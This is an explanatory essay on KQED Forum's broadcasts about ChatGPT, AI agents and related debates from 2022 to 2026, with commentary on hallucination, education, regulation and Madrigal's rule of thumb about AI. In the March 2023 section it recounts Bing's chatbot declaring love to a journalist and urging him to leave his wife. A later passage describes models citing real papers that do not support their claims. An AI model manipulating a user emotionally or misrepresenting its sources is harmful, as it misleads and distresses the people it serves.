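# Alexis Madrigal's KQED Forum coverage of ChatGPT and generative AI

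## The programme, its host and the arrival of ChatGPT in December 2022

Forum is a live call-in programme on KQED, a public radio station in San Francisco. It runs for two hours every weekday morning, and the journalist Alexis Madrigal is one of its two regular hosts. Since December 2022 the programme has repeatedly covered generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request, and especially chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use by conversing with them. Madrigal hosted some of those hours and colleagues hosted others, so not all of the coverage reflects his own questions and views.

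In each hour of Forum, the host introduces a subject, discusses it with a few guests, and puts listeners' questions and stories to them. Listeners can phone during the broadcast or write by email, on social media or on Discord, an online chat service where KQED runs a community for the programme. Forum's two hours are almost separate shows, and a different editor or producer leads the team behind each. According to KQED's *Forum with Mina Kim and Alexis Madrigal*, Madrigal hosts the first hour, at 9 a.m., which features voices from the Bay Area, while Mina Kim hosts the second, at 10, which focuses on California as a whole.

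According to WordDisk's *Forum (KQED)*, Kevin Pursglove started Forum in 1990 as a political talk show. Michael Krasny, a professor and former commercial radio host, ran it from 1993 until he retired in February 2021. Kim had become co-host in July 2020. KQED tried out several guest hosts in the months after Krasny left and then chose Madrigal.

Before he hosted Forum, Madrigal was a staff writer at Wired and then a senior editor at The Atlantic, where he covered technology, according to his biography on the KQED page for *Dream Machines*, a later series he hosts with the novelist Robin Sloan. He had also made a podcast, *Containers*, and co-founded the COVID Tracking Project, which compiled figures on tests, cases and deaths from the American states during the pandemic. His book *The Pacific Circuit* is about Oakland. He has held visiting posts at the Information School and the Center for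 Science, Technology, Medicine, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. When chatbots arrived, he had spent years explaining Silicon Valley's products to general readers and had worked with official pandemic figures that came in late and didn't match, but he was not a specialist in machine learning.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. A few weeks later, a New York radio host asked the technology columnist Kevin Roose what it was. He called it a large language model and then "basically a chatbot", according to the transcript of WNYC's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI*. Both descriptions are fair, since the chatbot is the program that people type into and the large language model is the part that generates the reply.

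A large language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers run existing text through the model, and at each point it computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the predictions reflect grammar, style and a great deal of factual information, because all of these help to predict text.

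ChatGPT uses the same mechanism to answer a question. The software passes the question to the model, which computes probabilities for the first piece of a reply. The software picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT further for conversation. People wrote example answers and ranked the system's attempts, and the company adjusted the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Much of ChatGPT's patient, helpful manner comes from this training.

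No step in this process checks whether the reply is true. That hardly matters on common subjects, where thousands of writers have stated the facts correctly and the likely continuation is also the true one, but it matters a lot on rare subjects. If someone asks for the title of an obscure poet's first book, the training text may contain almost nothing about the poet but countless sentences that give the titles of first books, so a title of the right shape will score well whether or not the book exists. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination, and it reads as smoothly as a correct one. OpenAI admitted at the start that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The human rankings only partly fix this, because a person who doesn't know the subject can easily prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right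 one.

Readers make the problem worse, through no fault of their own, because they are used to treating fluency as a sign of knowledge. Someone who writes fluently about physics has usually learned some physics, but a chatbot's fluency is not good evidence of knowledge. The same habit can make a chatbot's remarks about itself sound like testimony. In KPBS's *How chatbots highlight the good, the bad and the weird* (2023), a programme from San Diego's public radio station, the presenter Maureen Cavanaugh told listeners that ChatGPT "says not to worry", and a soothing sentence followed about balancing the benefits of AI against the concerns. A great many people had already written sentences like it, so it is very weak evidence on whether to worry.

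### The broadcast of 13 December 2022

Forum's coverage of chatbots starts with an hour on ChatGPT, titled "OpenAI Brings Scarily Convincing New Chatbot to the Public", which aired thirteen days after the chatbot's release. Kim probably hosted it, so nothing in it can safely be attributed to Madrigal. Play Podcasts' *KQED's Forum* lists the guests as Nitasha Tiku, who reported on tech culture for The Washington Post; Roose, of The New York Times; and Daniel Herman, a high-school teacher from Berkeley.

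KQED's *OpenAI Brings Scarily Convincing New Chatbot to the Public* advertised mostly charming uses for ChatGPT, such as teaching physics, writing in verse, holding a witty conversation and composing a letter from Santa Claus. It also mentioned two abuses that critics feared, cheating and the spread of falsehoods. The description's claim that ChatGPT refined its accuracy "with constant user feedback" is misleading. OpenAI collected users' ratings and could use them for later versions, but the model did not learn from people as they talked to it, so one user's correction did not improve the answers given to the next.

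Roose (2022) had already called ChatGPT "the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public" in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*. That comparison with earlier chatbots left open how good ChatGPT was at any particular job. Herman had tried it on a job he knew well.

### Herman and the end of school English

Herman taught English at Maybeck High School, a private school in Berkeley, and had been teaching for about twelve years. His essay "The End of High-School English" had appeared in The Atlantic four days before the broadcast, and Bowdoin College published excerpts under the title *Chatbot GPT and The End of High School English* (Herman, 2022). Herman began by noting that students had avoided the reading since the 1950s with CliffsNotes study guides, and that YouTube had made this easier. But until ChatGPT, every student who didn't plagiarise outright eventually had to face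 a blank page alone. Herman thought ChatGPT could remove that moment and might end the writing assignment altogether.

His evidence was a few days of trying out ChatGPT. Marketplace's *ChatGPT can write English essays … quite well* reports that he gave it a range of prompts, some from his own classes, and found the results "on target". In the essay he went further and rated its output above most of the writing an average teacher or professor sees. This is one experienced teacher's impression, formed knowing which essays came from a machine, and he doesn't describe any systematic marking. The claim was still modest in that he compared ChatGPT with ordinary student work and conceded that the results wouldn't give anyone goosebumps.

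The experience made Herman doubt two things he had always told his classes. The first was that everyone needs basic competence in writing, if only for college applications, cover letters and emails to the boss. The second was that a writer has to learn the rules before breaking them, as Picasso did.

In his experience, some students are still learning grammar and punctuation, some have learned those and are working on argument and organisation, and a fortunate few can attend to tone and rhythm. He hoped that software might now take care of the basics and put every student in the last group at once. This is the least convincing part of the essay. A student who has never had to put an argument in order may struggle to notice when a machine has put one in the wrong order, and someone who has written very few sentences may not develop an ear for rhythm.

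His point about what writing signals is much harder to answer. A cover letter, he argued, shows an employer that the applicant is competent and can explain something clearly, but reveals little about whether the applicant can do the job. A written exam works in much the same way. Once anyone can produce a clear letter in seconds, it no longer sets an applicant apart. The argument holds even if ChatGPT is neither brilliant nor reliable, because it depends only on passable writing being available at almost no cost, as it already was by December 2022.

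Many teachers were responding by assigning handwritten or in-class essays. Herman found this shortsighted because it dealt with how to get around the software but not with whether the assignment was still worth setting. He judged writing by whether it helped students think critically, argue carefully and understand their own minds, which he saw as his real work. He believed that unconventional, exploratory writing could do that very well. Most school writing, however, drills the basics, and he couldn't decide whether a machine that took over the basics was more like the calculator, which spares people the tedium of long division, or the player piano, which plays the notes without human feeling.

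The calculator comparison is right if the essay matters as a product, and schools can then let the essay go. But if students learn to think by struggling to write, a machine that writes the essay for them also removes the lesson, and the in-class essay that Herman dismissed starts to look quite sensible. He seems to have held a bit of both views.

One reply, in Inside Higher Ed, objected more to the title of Herman's essay than to its substance. It said the essay was really about relevance, creativity and assessment rather than the end of school English. The humanities had struggled with these questions for decades, and ChatGPT was one more reason to address them. The reply also criticized a sample answer to a college-application prompt for lacking humanity and emotion, and predicted that it would fail an admissions review. That is a fair criticism of ChatGPT's prose, but it does little to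 weaken Herman's argument, which was about the average assignment.

Herman himself more or less settled on the calculator comparison. *Let AI do it* (Jacobs, 2023) reported that by September 2023 he was saying "good-bye and good riddance" to teaching the essay and moving his classes from writing to reading. His twelfth-graders spend a semester on *Moby-Dick*. One of them had worked for weeks on a research paper about whaling and global capitalism, then watched ChatGPT produce a similar paper in seconds the day before it was due.

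### Who hosted, and what survives

KQED named no host in its description of the December 2022 hour or in its episode notes. The evidence for Kim is the order of episodes on Play Podcasts, which lists the newest first. The ChatGPT hour appears above the other hour from the same day, which suggests that it aired in the 10 a.m. slot. A broadcast on chatbots from 2 March 2023 appears below the other hour from that day, and its host is certain because one of the guests, the software developer Simon Willison, named him. Willison (2023), in *How to Wrap Our Heads Around These New Shockingly Fluent Chatbots*, described Forum as a call-in show "hosted by Alexis Madrigal".

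Even a firm time slot wouldn't prove who hosted an episode, since other journalists fill in. KQED's page data gives each episode an author number, which is 11757 for Madrigal, 243 for Kim, and 251 for Rachael Myrow, the senior editor of KQED's Silicon Valley desk and a regular guest host. Myrow's number is on a 10 a.m. hour from November 2025 that would normally have been Kim's. It is also on a September 2024 episode about AI and video-game performers, so an episode's subject doesn't reliably identify the host either.

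For most of the early broadcasts, the written record is a paragraph or so of description and a list of guests. The descriptions are announcements, usually phrased as "we'll talk about", and KQED posted the one for that November 2025 hour three days before it aired. They are good evidence of how the programme framed a subject in advance and who came to discuss it, but they contain little evidence of what anyone said in the 55 minutes that followed.

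Some later episodes have partial transcripts, which show much more of what was said. The transcript for 26 February 2026, an hour on the newer AI tools with Tiku again among the guests, opens with Madrigal giving his name. KQED warns there that the text is computer-generated and may contain errors even after staff review. Exact quotations from these transcripts therefore need some caution, and a question missing from a partial transcript may well have come up on air.

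KQED also uses generative AI on the programme's archive. In Current's *How KQED is enriching its ‘Forum’ archive with generative AI*, Lowell Robinson, KQED's senior producer of voice and AI, describes Ask Forum, an assistant on the programme's Discord server. It uses a large language model to find old episodes from questions in everyday language, and for selected interviews it answers questions from the transcript. Robinson reports that relying on the transcript minimises hallucinations, by which he means guests, topics or information from outside the interview. That is plausible, although the assistant will repeat any errors in the transcript.

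## The broadcasts of 2023 and 2024: fluency, error, art and the classroom

The first hour on chatbots that Madrigal certainly hosted, "How to Wrap Our Heads Around These New Shockingly Fluent Chatbots", aired on Thursday 2 March 2023. Willison's blog post about it is dated 3 March, but Play Podcasts lists it under the 2nd, and Willison's later notes also put it on a Thursday. ChatGPT was three months old. Microsoft was trying out a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot had become notorious for producing declarations of love for Roose during a long conversation.

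In its announcement, KQED observed that people "struggle to imagine anything that could master our language without tremendous intelligence". The chatbot can write in any style about anything, so either it is less intelligent than it sounds or learning to write that well involves some intelligence.

The panel leaned towards the view that chatbots are less intelligent than they sound. Willison appeared with Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer who had just published an essay comparing ChatGPT to a blurry image, and Claire Leibowicz, head of AI and media integrity at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that draws up guidelines for the technology. None of them worked for a company that built chatbots. Forum's production team had invited Willison after noticing his post about Bing, and he joined by Zoom from a data-journalism conference in Nashville.

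KQED put the recording online. The fullest written account is *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (Willison, 2023), which includes timed excerpts from a transcript that Willison made with OpenAI's speech-recognition software and then edited. The excerpts are his own answers, and he summarises what two callers said. One answer follows a question, presumably Madrigal's, about how he had worked out for himself what these models do. The account leaves out the wording of that question and everything Chiang and Leibowicz said.

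### Willison on Bing, and two callers

About five minutes into the hour, Willison discussed Roose's conversation with Bing, which he thought accidentally showed exactly how language models work. Bing had told Roose that he was married but not happy, married but not satisfied, married but not in love. Willison said that no human being would talk like that, but that each sentence was likely to follow the last. He called the episode "one of the most monumental software bugs of all time" because a search engine had tried to get a user to leave his wife.

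This explains the repetition well and makes the exchange much less sinister. Willison's broader claim, that all these models can do is predict what comes next, correctly describes the task but doesn't limit what a model may have to work out to do it well. For example, anyone predicting the next line of a proof will do better if they can follow the proof.

Willison came close to saying this himself a quarter of an hour later. He had trained small models on his laptop, one on the works of Shakespeare and another on twenty years of his own blog, and they produced text with the right style but no meaning. He said ChatGPT was the same thing, trained for months on terabytes of text instead of for fifteen minutes on a few megabytes. But above a certain size, models start to summarise, write poems and produce working code, and researchers weren't sure why. Someone had even got Bing to play chess,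 and about nine in ten of its moves were legal. His remark about prediction is compatible with these abilities if models acquire them by getting better at predicting, but then "only predicting" is a weak criticism.

He also warned listeners that chatbots are "deceptively difficult to use", because the empty text box doesn't show where they fail. His two examples were mathematical puzzles and made-up facts. The mathematics example described the models of early 2023 and is long out of date.

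One caller had asked a chatbot for help with some code and received an answer that relied on an API (a set of commands that one program offers to others) that didn't exist. The caller had stopped trusting it for programming. Willison, who designs APIs, disagreed slightly. He found that an invented command was sometimes one that ought to exist, because the models are good at consistency, which API designers want. That helps someone who can build the missing command, but the caller just needed a program that ran. Unlike most false statements, though, an invented command at least causes a failure as soon as anyone runs the code.

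Another caller asked whether human beings aren't "also statistically created language models". Willison said he was no neurologist and could offer only a personal feeling, but he guessed that a small part of the brain might work a bit like one. He thought general intelligence would need additional models for telling truth from fiction, planning and logic. The caller's question exposed a weak point in the programme's assumption that people are fluent because they are intelligent.

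### Chiang's photocopier

Chiang sets out his side of the argument in the essay KQED cited when it announced him as a guest. Willison (2023) had called the essay's central analogy "brilliant" on the day it appeared, in a blog post also titled *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, so the two men largely agreed before the broadcast.

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopying error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were 14.13. The company called in a computer scientist, David Kriesel, because a modern Xerox copier scans the page, compresses the image to save space, and prints the compressed version.

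Lossless compression makes a file smaller but lets software restore it exactly, which matters for text and computer programs. Lossy compression permanently discards some of the information and restores an approximation, which is usually fine for photographs and music. The copier used a lossy format that stores one of several similar patches of an image and reuses it for the others, and it had treated the three labels as similar enough to share a patch. The workers would have known not to trust a blurry copy, but this one showed two wrong numbers that were perfectly legible.

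Chiang then asks the reader to imagine losing the internet for ever and wanting to save all the web's text on a private server with one per cent of the necessary space. A program could store statistical regularities in the text instead of the words themselves. Nobody could look up an exact quotation, but the server could answer questions with the gist of what the web had contained. He argues that ChatGPT is much like this server, and so resembles a blurry JPEG, the common lossy format for photographs, except that its approximations are in grammatical prose and don't look blurry.

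The compression analogy can account for invented facts. Software often restores discarded data by estimating from what lies on either side, as an image program fills in a lost pixel by averaging its neighbours. If ninety-nine per cent of the original has gone, much of the reconstruction will be fabricated. As with the room labels, readers can catch the fabrications only by checking the original. The ninety-nine per cent figure comes from Chiang's thought experiment, and he had no measurement of how much ChatGPT loses.

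Chiang explains why calling something a compression program might not be as dismissive as it sounds. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter offers a prize for compressing a one-gigabyte sample of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file without loss. The zip format reduces it to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115. Hutter believes that the greatest compression requires understanding the text. Chiang illustrates this with a file of a million sums, for which the best compression would probably be a calculator program, since it could restore every sum and also do new ones.

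Chiang didn't think ChatGPT's compression amounted to understanding, and his main evidence was arithmetic. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five-digit numbers it was right only ten per cent of the time, apparently because it failed to carry the one. Most of its correct answers appear nowhere on the web, so it hadn't just memorised them, but it hadn't learned the rules of arithmetic either. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT's essays seem more impressive because it rephrases its sources. Teachers take a student's own words as a sign of learning, and a program that quoted the web exactly would look like an ordinary search engine.

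### Frozen concentrate

The best reply to the essay came a week later, on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) points out that a JPEG is an attempt to recover one particular picture, whereas a chatbot asked for an encyclopedia article doesn't need to recover the existing one, because many others would be as good or better. The post compares a language model to frozen orange juice. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes the water from juice, and the chatbot adds new randomness to make something of the same kind.

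The post also puts this mathematically. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and a perfect lossless compressor would find that program. A lossy compressor settles for a shorter program whose output differs somewhat from x. What the post has in mind for a language model is a program p that describes a whole set of m texts, with x among them, such that

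|p| + log m ≈ K(x).

Here |p| is the number of bits needed to describe the set, and log m is the number needed to pick x out of it. If there are 1,024 possible articles, ten bits are enough to identify one. An ideal chatbot would keep p, discard those ten bits, and choose an article from the set at random. This wouldn't reduce quality if every article in the set is equally good.

This seems right about wording, since the user wants new sentences and it is odd to count them as damage. The argument is much weaker on facts. There are thousands of good ways to write a short biography of a poet, but the poet has only one date of birth. If the set is loose enough to include biographies with the wrong date, a random choice will often have the wrong date and read just as well. Computational Complexity concedes that no algorithm can find the ideal p in general and that real systems will sometimes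 make mistakes. One reader replied that the "original picture" could be the knowledge in the training text, not its exact characters, and on that reading Chiang's analogy still works for facts. Another critic, Domenic, called the analogy "wrong and misleading" in *chatgpt simulacrum*, but sensibly added that people who need an analogy won't get much from scientific papers refuting one, and should have a better one instead.

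Saving a JPEG again and again makes it worse, so if Chiang's comparison holds, text from one model should be poor material for training the next. He had predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's output out of the training data for GPT-4, and said the analogy would no longer apply once models wrote text as good as the text they had learned from. Eleven days after the broadcast, as Willison reported, a Stanford team released Alpaca, which it had made by giving a small Facebook model further training on 52,000 examples derived from an OpenAI model. The training cost less than $600, and in early tests Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model. This was only a partial test and doesn't quite refute Chiang, since the Facebook model had already learned from ordinary text and Alpaca only matched the model that supplied its examples. But developers have since made model-written text a routine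 part of training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each copy is worse than the last.

He was less sure whether anyone could stop the fabrication while keeping the useful rephrasing, and expected to find out soon. In late 2026 leading models still made things up, some much more often than others. Compression doesn't make fabrication inevitable, even where information is lost, because a language model can at least answer that it doesn't know, whereas Xerox's copier couldn't leave an unclear label blank.

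### Sloan's complaint

Robin Sloan, the novelist who later joined Madrigal on *Dream Machines*, wrote about the broadcast eight days after it aired. In *Phase change*, Sloan (2023) thought the guests' "critical deflation" was useful, because the hype was so strong that any corrective was welcome, but not nearly enough. Language models had repeatedly surprised their makers, which he didn't think was true of the personal computer or the iPhone. As the models grew, new abilities had appeared as suddenly as water freezes, and he expected more to follow. He thought critics who wanted humility from engineers should offer some imagination in return.

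That is a little unfair to Willison, who had told listeners about the unexpected abilities and called them a great mystery. It is fairer to Chiang, who based much of his argument on what GPT-3 couldn't do. Developments since then have mostly supported Sloan's view. But when he tried to imagine what a tool for turning almost any text into almost any other could do for the small olive-oil company he helps run, he concluded that it couldn't do much. The company mostly moves physical things around, and he likes to answer the customers himself.

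### Writing, and the colleges in October 2023

Herman hoped software could take over the basics of school writing, but Chiang argued in his essay that this would remove the part that teaches people to write. Writers produce a lot of unoriginal work before they produce anything original, and they learn what prose can do by spending hours choosing words and moving sentences around. He described a first draft as "an original idea expressed poorly". The writer can feel the gap between the draft and what they meant, and that feeling guides the revision. A chatbot's draft expresses an unoriginal idea clearly, so the writer has much less to guide a revision.

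He was sure that someone could use ChatGPT's quirks to make art, as artists have done with photocopiers, but most artists do good work without a photocopier. He admitted that nobody can speak for all writers, and he offered no evidence from classrooms.

In October 2023, Forum aired *How Colleges are Navigating the New World of AI Chatbots*, which asked whether ChatGPT would revolutionise higher education or "simply lead to widespread cheating and plagiarism". The episode's host is not known. Chiang's worry falls between these two possibilities, because a student who uses a chatbot with the teacher's permission isn't cheating but could still learn less.

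The guests were better chosen than the question. Francesca Caparas taught English at De Anza College, a community college, Jenae Cohn ran the Center for Teaching and Learning at UC Berkeley, and Beth McMurtrie covered the subject for The Chronicle of Higher Education. The December 2022 panel had discussed students' essays without a student, but this one included two, Andrew Yu from UC Davis and Jennifer Tran from Berkeley, who represented students on a faculty committee on teaching.

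### Voices, labour and regulation in 2024

KQED's *artificial intelligence* listing includes an hour on deepfakes and the 2024 election, with no host named, but no episode about image generators. On 8 August 2024, Madrigal hosted an episode on voice cloning with Evan Ratliff, a journalist who had used easily available software to clone his own voice. The clone could answer calls, hold conversations and do some of his work, and Ratliff described the results in a podcast, *Shell Game*. Such software usually turns the caller's speech into text, has a language model write a reply, and reads the reply aloud in the copied voice.

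According to KQED, the strangest moments came when Ratliff's clones talked to one another and made up a new life for him. This was probably ordinary hallucination, but a familiar voice makes the inventions more persuasive because people are used to recognising one another by voice. KQED promised a conversation with both Ratliff and his clone, so listeners could judge the imitation for themselves.

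Mina Kim, not Madrigal, hosted the episode of 27 August on the people whose work goes into AI. Her guest was James Muldoon, who co-wrote *Feeding the Machine*, a book about the data annotators, content moderators and others who do repetitive work for long hours and low pay. An earlier Forum episode, again with no host named, covered how governments should regulate AI. Rachael Myrow hosted the November 2024 hour on Silicon Valley under a second Trump presidency.

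On 29 August 2024, Madrigal hosted an hour on California's attempt to regulate AI. The state legislature had passed SB 1047, co-written by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, the day before. The bill required safety tests for advanced models that cost more than $100 million, a means of shutting down a model that went wrong, and protection for whistleblowers. KQED said the bill targeted misinformation, cyberattacks and new biological weapons. Misinformation doesn't really fit that list, because the bill was aimed at mass casualties and damage on the scale of hundreds of millions of dollars.

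The guests were three journalists: Myrow, Cecilia Kang of The New York Times and Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg. They could report what each side thought, but the panel included no one who had written the bill or who worked for the companies it would have regulated. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

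## The broadcasts of 2025 and 2026: from chatbots to agents and AGI

Two of Forum's hours on AI in 2025 were about money. In April the guest was Gary Rivlin, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist who had spent more than a year following founders and venture capitalists who hoped to get rich from generative AI. KQED's *Artificial Intelligence’s Promises and Perils with Gary Rivlin* describes Microsoft, Meta and Google as giants trying to keep up, and presents his book, *AI Valley*, as a guide to the technology's recent past and future. Rivlin could explain why people were investing, but their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the products work, since an early backer can sell at a profit long before anyone knows whether they do.

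The other hour, *If We Are in an AI Bubble, What Happens if it Pops?*, aired in early November. The guests were Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who had co-written an article on how an AI crash might happen, and Brian Merchant, who had suggested that AI might be "the ultimate bubble". Neither guest was there to defend the boom. In its announcement, KQED credited AI with 1.1% of American economic growth in the first half of the year. That would be trivial, and KQED almost certainly meant 1.1 percentage points, a large share of the total in an economy that usually grows by two or three per cent a year.

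In May, Tiku returned for a panel with two other reporters, Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal and Kylie Robison of Wired. KQED's *What’s Next in Artificial Intelligence?* put chatbots that promise to be a friend, which people were already using, alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system that could do the full range of human intellectual work. KQED promised to discuss how much AI "may — or may not — change the way we live".

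In the July episode on college writing, Hua Hsu, a New Yorker writer who teaches literature at Bard College, discussed what students might be losing, and learning, because of AI. This was a better question than the October 2023 episode's choice between revolution and cheating. According to KQED's *What A.I. Means for College Writing*, some students used AI to organise ideas or polish phrasing, and others used it to complete whole assignments. Professors were replacing take-home essays with blue books (the booklets American students use for handwritten exams), trying oral exams, or building AI into their courses. A blue book shows what a student can write unaided in an hour, but it leaves no time for revision, when Chiang thought much of the learning happens. Oral exams test understanding well but take up a professor's whole week.

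KQED did not name a host for any of these four episodes. The bubble episode aired at 9 a.m., Madrigal's usual time. Play Podcasts lists the Hsu episode above the other episode from 24 July, on the history of Alcatraz, which suggests that the Hsu episode aired at 10 a.m. and that Kim hosted it.

### Madrigal's rule

The broadcast of 26 February 2026 is much better documented. It covered AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as files, code and online services to carry out a task in several steps. KQED's *AI is Changing Fast. How Are You Using It Now?* (2026) quotes an observer who found the newer tools less like a souped-up search engine and "more of a junior staffer". Madrigal's guests were Tiku, who had by then left The Washington Post, Maxwell Zeff of Wired, and Heather Kelly, a reporter on technology in everyday life.

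Madrigal began with the listeners who dislike AI. They distrust the companies' motives, worry about the environmental cost, and think big technology firms are forcing the tools on people who don't want them. He said he sympathized with many of these concerns and had covered technology for too long to imagine that AI would be harmless or "even necessarily a net good".

But he also thought that many people outside the industry had an outdated picture of what the tools could do. As a rule of thumb, he said, they are "bad to very bad at human things", such as making art, writing interesting prose or surprising people with insight. They are "astounding" at what he called computer things. His examples were finding summaries or outliers in a huge dataset, coding a small connector between internet services, and answering annoyingly complex questions about a company's logistics. He added that the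 tools aren't oracles, and they do these jobs so well when they have reliable documents and data to work from.

That last condition matters because a model that would otherwise invent the title of an obscure poet's first book can copy the right one if given the poet's bibliography. Someone who caught ChatGPT making up facts in 2022 would have learned very little about how it handled a spreadsheet in 2026.

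The line between human and computer things is harder to defend. Until recently only people wrote code, and people usually untangled the logistics. Spotting an outlier that everyone else had missed arguably counts as an insight, too. But the results of Madrigal's computer things are all fairly easy to check. Someone can test whether a connector passes the data along. It is harder to settle whether a paragraph is interesting, because two good editors can disagree about it. The rule makes more sense if "computer things" means work that is easy to check, although Madrigal didn't put it that way.

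### The member numbers

His own example fits this reading. He and his wife run a membership programme, and each new member needs a number and an entry in a Google spreadsheet. Madrigal used to assign the numbers by hand. After Anthropic launched Claude CoWork, he began connecting his documents and online services to Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He asked it to write code to check for new memberships and update the spreadsheet. Claude also showed him how to put the code on a cloud service and get an API key, a kind of password that lets one program use another.

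The job is simple. A program of this kind has to fetch the list of members, find anyone who isn't yet in the sheet, read the last number used, add one, and write a new row. Few households employ a programmer, though a competent one could have written this program at any time in the past fifteen years.

As Madrigal described it, Claude wrote the program and the program numbers the members. This is safer than asking a chatbot to number each member, because an ordinary program follows the same steps every time and won't invent a member. It can still contain a mistake, and a badly written script might give two people the same number if they join at the same moment. But the mistake would be visible in the sheet, and it wouldn't recur once somebody corrected the code. The API key is a more serious worry, since anyone who obtained it might be able to use whatever service it gives access to.

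Madrigal said they had automated half a dozen household processes in this way, and that doing so had "fundamentally changed" how he thought about the tools. It also reminded him of Yahoo Pipes, an old service for connecting tools, which he thought never quite worked.

### Time, friction and the companies that saw no gain

He asked Kelly whether she was actually saving time or just creating different work. She thought, optimistically, that she was saving time, but then she would wonder what other project to try, and suddenly it was 11 p.m. and she was scrolling through TikTok. Checking the AI's work also added time. If entering a member by hand takes a minute and setting up a script like Madrigal's takes four hours, the script makes up its setup time by the 240th member, provided that it never needs repair. Automating a task that comes up only once saves time only if the setup and the run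 together take less time than doing the task by hand.

Borrowing a phrase from Tiku, Kelly described the benefit as removing friction that perhaps should never have existed. Madrigal then asked how we know which friction was good and necessary and which we should eliminate.

Tiku answered the second half. She was frustrated that she needed separate apps for Slack, Signal, iMessage and Google Sheets, and that she had to reformat information from a court database. Companies keep their systems closed and there is no standard format, so people do the busywork. She thought anything that benefits the user rather than the corporation that owns the data was a positive.

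This is a good test for a court database, but it doesn't identify which friction is worth keeping. A student who has an agent write an essay is the user, and is delighted with the result that evening, but doesn't get the practice of writing it. Some barriers between apps are useful too. People choose Signal because it keeps their messages private, and they may not want an agent copying those messages into a spreadsheet.

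Madrigal also raised a puzzle about productivity. He said that most companies in a big survey of AI use in the Fortune 500 had reported no increase, yet only months later AI companies were saying that they no longer wrote code themselves and were using Claude to make the next version of Claude. He didn't name the survey, and what its result means depends on what it measured. A company's overall output may not change even though a few teams work much faster, and managers asked for their impressions may be thinking of a chatbot they bought the year before.

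Madrigal asked Zeff to explain how the coding worked. Zeff said an engineer might type an instruction to add a menu to a website, and the agent, which has access to the website's code, would find where the menu should go and create it. Work that had taken an hour or two now took a minute of typing, although engineers still reviewed the code. People at technology companies told him their work had changed dramatically in six months, and many saw December 2025 as the turning point. Journalists, lawyers, doctors and people in finance weren't quite experiencing the same shift.

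Both halves of the puzzle could be true, because software engineers are a small part of most large companies but make up much of the staff at AI companies. AI companies also have an obvious interest in advertising their own tools, though Zeff's engineers gave much the same account. In McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson adds that organisations have to change their processes and retrain their staff to get the full benefit. Madrigal avoided this problem with the membership list because he managed the work, did it and checked the spreadsheet himself.

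The broadcast ran for almost 55 minutes, according to KQED, and the transcript stops at the first break, just after Madrigal asked listeners how they used the tools. He had promised to try to reconcile the new uses with the worries he had listed, but the transcript is nearly all about the uses.

### The rule nine months later

Insight was the first of the qualities Madrigal had described as human that AI matched. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

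If insight means finding a way to prove something no one had been able to prove for 167 years, the tools were clearly no longer bad at it. Madrigal could still be right in a narrower sense. Sloan (2026) chose one sentence to represent the new era: "The Riemann Hypothesis is proven, but not yet understood." Mathematicians want a proof to show them why something is true, and a correct proof may not do that. Still, it would be odd to deny that an insight occurred because people don't yet understand it. Madrigal was describing the tools of February, so the proof doesn't show that he was wrong about those. But people use a rule like his to guess what comes next, and this part of it held for less than a year.

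Jungwon Byun, a guest on *Dream Machines*, his podcast with Sloan, had offered a reason to expect this. Byun co-founded Elicit, an Oakland company that makes an AI research tool for scientists. One customer, a research director at a large drug company, used it to map about 16,000 cancer drugs and look for openings. In KQED's *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (2026), Byun said she believed that human insight was "just really powerful search", in which people make several leaps of inference without noticing how. If so, computers could do it too. Her company depends on something like this being true. Searching the literature is also only part of science, and Byun herself said that anyone measuring how long cancer patients survive may have to wait ten years.

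Byun also gave a reason to doubt the half of Madrigal's rule that favors the models. Early chatbots cited papers that didn't exist, which a quick search would reveal. Newer models may link to a real paper that doesn't contain the claim, so the reader has to go through the whole paper to find out. Real documents therefore help only if the model uses them, and checking can take more work as the errors become rarer.

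Paid work can involve both of his categories. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When it was published, four months before the broadcast, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. This suggests a tool could be astounding at small connectors and still fail at nearly every complete job a client would pay for. But the score predates December 2025, when the engineers Zeff spoke to noticed the big change, so it is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

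The rule fits prose and art best, though the evidence there is also weakest. Sloan noticed AI-written text gradually appearing in the AI companies' own publications and giving everything a certain "smoothness". He much preferred Alpöge's note announcing the proof, because the mathematician's passion was so clear. He had a similar reaction to software that generates three-dimensional scenes for people to wander through. The detail dazzled him, but he lost interest within moments because everything was exactly what he would expect.

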